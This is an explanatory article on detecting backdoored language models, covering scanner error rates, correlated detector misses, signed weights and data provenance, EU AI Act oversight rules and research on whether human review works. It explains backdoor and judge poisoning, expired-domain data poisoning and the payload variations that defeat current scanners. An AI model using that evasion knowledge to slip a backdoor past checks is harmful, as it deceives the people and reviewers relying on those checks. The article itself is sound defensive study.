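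| True false positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| 5% | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| 21% | 88 | 2,079 | 4% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, a repository that deleted every flagged model would remove more than five clean models for each backdoored one, so someone has to investigate the flags. The scanner supplies candidate triggers, which an investigator can try on new prompts. For the clean model that came close to a false alarm, a person reading its answers could probably tell whether they contained anything harmful.

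Investigators make mistakes too. If they confirm 90% of the real backdoors and clear 90% of the false alarms, just over 60% of the models they confirm really have a backdoor, compared with 15% of the models the scanner flagged. But the process misses 21 of the 100 backdoored models instead of 12, because investigators clear some that the scanner caught. At four hours per model, the 583 investigations would take about 2,300 hours.

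People can also catch backdoors that the scanner misses by reviewing models that passed. In two of the five missed models, the top candidate was obviously part of the payload. Catching both would raise the detection rate to 38 of 41 and lower the chance of a backdoor after a clean result from 0.12% to 0.07%. Real payloads would rarely be so obvious. In the missed insecure-code model, the top candidate was an ordinary line that imports Flask, a common programming library.

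### When two checks add up

A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. For any two checks, A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If a scanner and a human reviewer miss backdoors independently, the chance that both miss one is the product of their miss rates. A scanner that misses 12% of backdoors and a reviewer who misses 20% would together miss 2.4%. Using both also produces more false alarms if the inspector investigates every model that either one flags. If each independently flags 5% of clean models, the combined false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

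Different detectors' misses are often not independent. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's scanner and BAIT both did worst on the small Distill-Qwen-1.5B models, missing 33% and 57% respectively. Averaged over the three model families that both scanners completed, Microsoft's scanner missed 17% and BAIT missed 29%. If these misses were independent, both scanners would miss the same 4.9%. If they were independent only within each family, both would miss the same 7.6%, because models that are hard for one scanner also tend to be hard for the other. The samples are small, and the real overlap could be larger.

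A second check can add almost nothing if it shares an assumption with the first. BAIT and Microsoft's main test both rely on the payload having much the same wording each time, so if the wording varies, clean scans from both would justify little more confidence than a clean scan from one.

Human reviewers can also share blind spots. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, most of the instructed reviewers who missed the outdated MD5 algorithm lacked the relevant knowledge, and a second reviewer with the same training could easily miss it too. An inspector also cannot assume that an AI judge is an independent check. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoning 1% of a judge's training data could triple the score it gave to an attacker's model.

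Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different kinds of evidence. Microsoft recommends protecting the systems that build and deliver a model, testing the model before release and monitoring it in use. If a scanner misses a trigger, a user could still notice the payload later, or an investigator could find an unexplained change to the weights.

### What provenance can show

Provenance records can help even with a backdoor that no efficient test of the model could detect, because using them doesn't require recognising a trigger or payload.

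Signed weights protect a model after its developer has finished it. The developer uses a hash function to turn the model file into a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature with a public key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check would detect an attacker's edits to a few neurons in a downloaded copy.

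A valid signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. An attacker who steals the key can sign a backdoored model, and so can a dishonest developer. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint, so a user of a modified model needs a new signature from whoever modified it and a reason to trust that person.

Data records cover an earlier stage. A useful record gives the source, date and fingerprint of each training document and names any AI model that generated it. The fingerprints matter because some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the pages can change. Tong and colleagues point out that attackers can buy expired domains that a dataset still refers to and so poison data that was clean at publication. Comparing fingerprints would reveal the substitution, but not poison that was already there when someone made the record, or documents that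 a dishonest developer left out.

Records also help after an incident. If an investigator traces a payload to examples from one contractor, the records show what else that contractor supplied and which other models were trained on it.

Reproducible training can expose omissions in a developer's account of how a model was trained. The developer discloses the code, data, settings and random numbers, and another organisation repeats the training. If the new weights match, the disclosed process produces this model, which makes secret extra data or later edits very unlikely. But repeating the training also reproduces any backdoor that came from the disclosed data, so someone still has to inspect the data. Repeating the training costs about as much as the original run. Differences in how computers round numbers can produce slightly different weights even when the disclosure is accurate, and a comparison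 that tolerates those differences may miss a small edit.

Checking provenance and scanning a model together give more assurance than either does alone. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, with 0.6 percentage points coming from tampering with downloaded copies and 0.4 from earlier stages. If the signing key is safe, a valid signature rules out the tampering and leaves about a 0.4% chance of a backdoor. If the remaining backdoors are like those in Microsoft's tests, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.05%.

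### What rules and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely.

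Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, so it doesn't require anyone to search for a backdoor before release. The power to override an output helps only if the overseer recognises that something is wrong. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. This protects against one person's mistake, but less well if both people trust the system too much.

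The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. "Where appropriate", providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a method or a minimum detection rate. Its wording about third parties also fits a poisoned download better than a backdoor planted by the provider.

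Neither article applies yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

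The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that providers who follow the published standards will be legally presumed to comply. The standards could therefore matter more in practice than the general wording of Article 15. If a standard required only a scan, a provider could use one that misses most kinds of backdoor. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

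*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks in detail. For generative AI, it covers prompt injection, misuse, the security of AI agents and supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises something the developer obtains from others, such as data or a pre-trained model. The OECD notes that it matches each category of attack with defences and assesses their limits. The classification gives buyers and developers a common vocabulary for asking which attacks a test covered, but it does not offer certification for models.

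### Whether oversight makes a system safer or only more acceptable

Human review can make people trust a system without making it safer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found that people usually cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

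The evidence for the first problem comes mostly from predictive tools. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

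Green's second problem is that the employee who approves each decision can be blamed for a system's errors, even though managers chose the system and vendors built it. A company could create the same problem by adopting a coding assistant and making its developers approve every change. If the assistant had a backdoor that inserted weak encryption, the developers would be responsible for catching it, although most developers in Oh and colleagues' poisoning experiment accepted such code.

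Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. They argue that oversight works if the person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what happens. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
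- **Self-control:** they can make a decision and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be too dull for anyone to do this.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Hidden manipulation is a hard case for this account because the attacker tries to deny the overseer epistemic access. Even a motivated reviewer with full authority to block a release cannot act on a backdoor without some sign of it. Better tools and provenance records can provide that sign.

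Other responses would change the organisation around the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just adding a person to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that oversight may need to be spread across several people, levels of management and organisations. It also takes into account the risks that human intervention introduces, such as an investigator clearing a backdoored model.

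Green's own remedy partly resembles these replies. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. The evidence against it therefore doesn't show that audits before release fail, and the saboteur audit is one that succeeded. Audits can still give false reassurance, especially if a company announces that experts reviewed its model without saying what problems they could have detected.

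*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways to check oversight that range from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has training and a stop button, while a trial can measure whether the reviewer notices a problem and uses the button. For backdoors, an organisation could secretly add backdoored test models to its reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. If the reviewers caught all 20 of 20 test models, their true detection rate would be at least 86% at 95% confidence, though only for similar backdoors.
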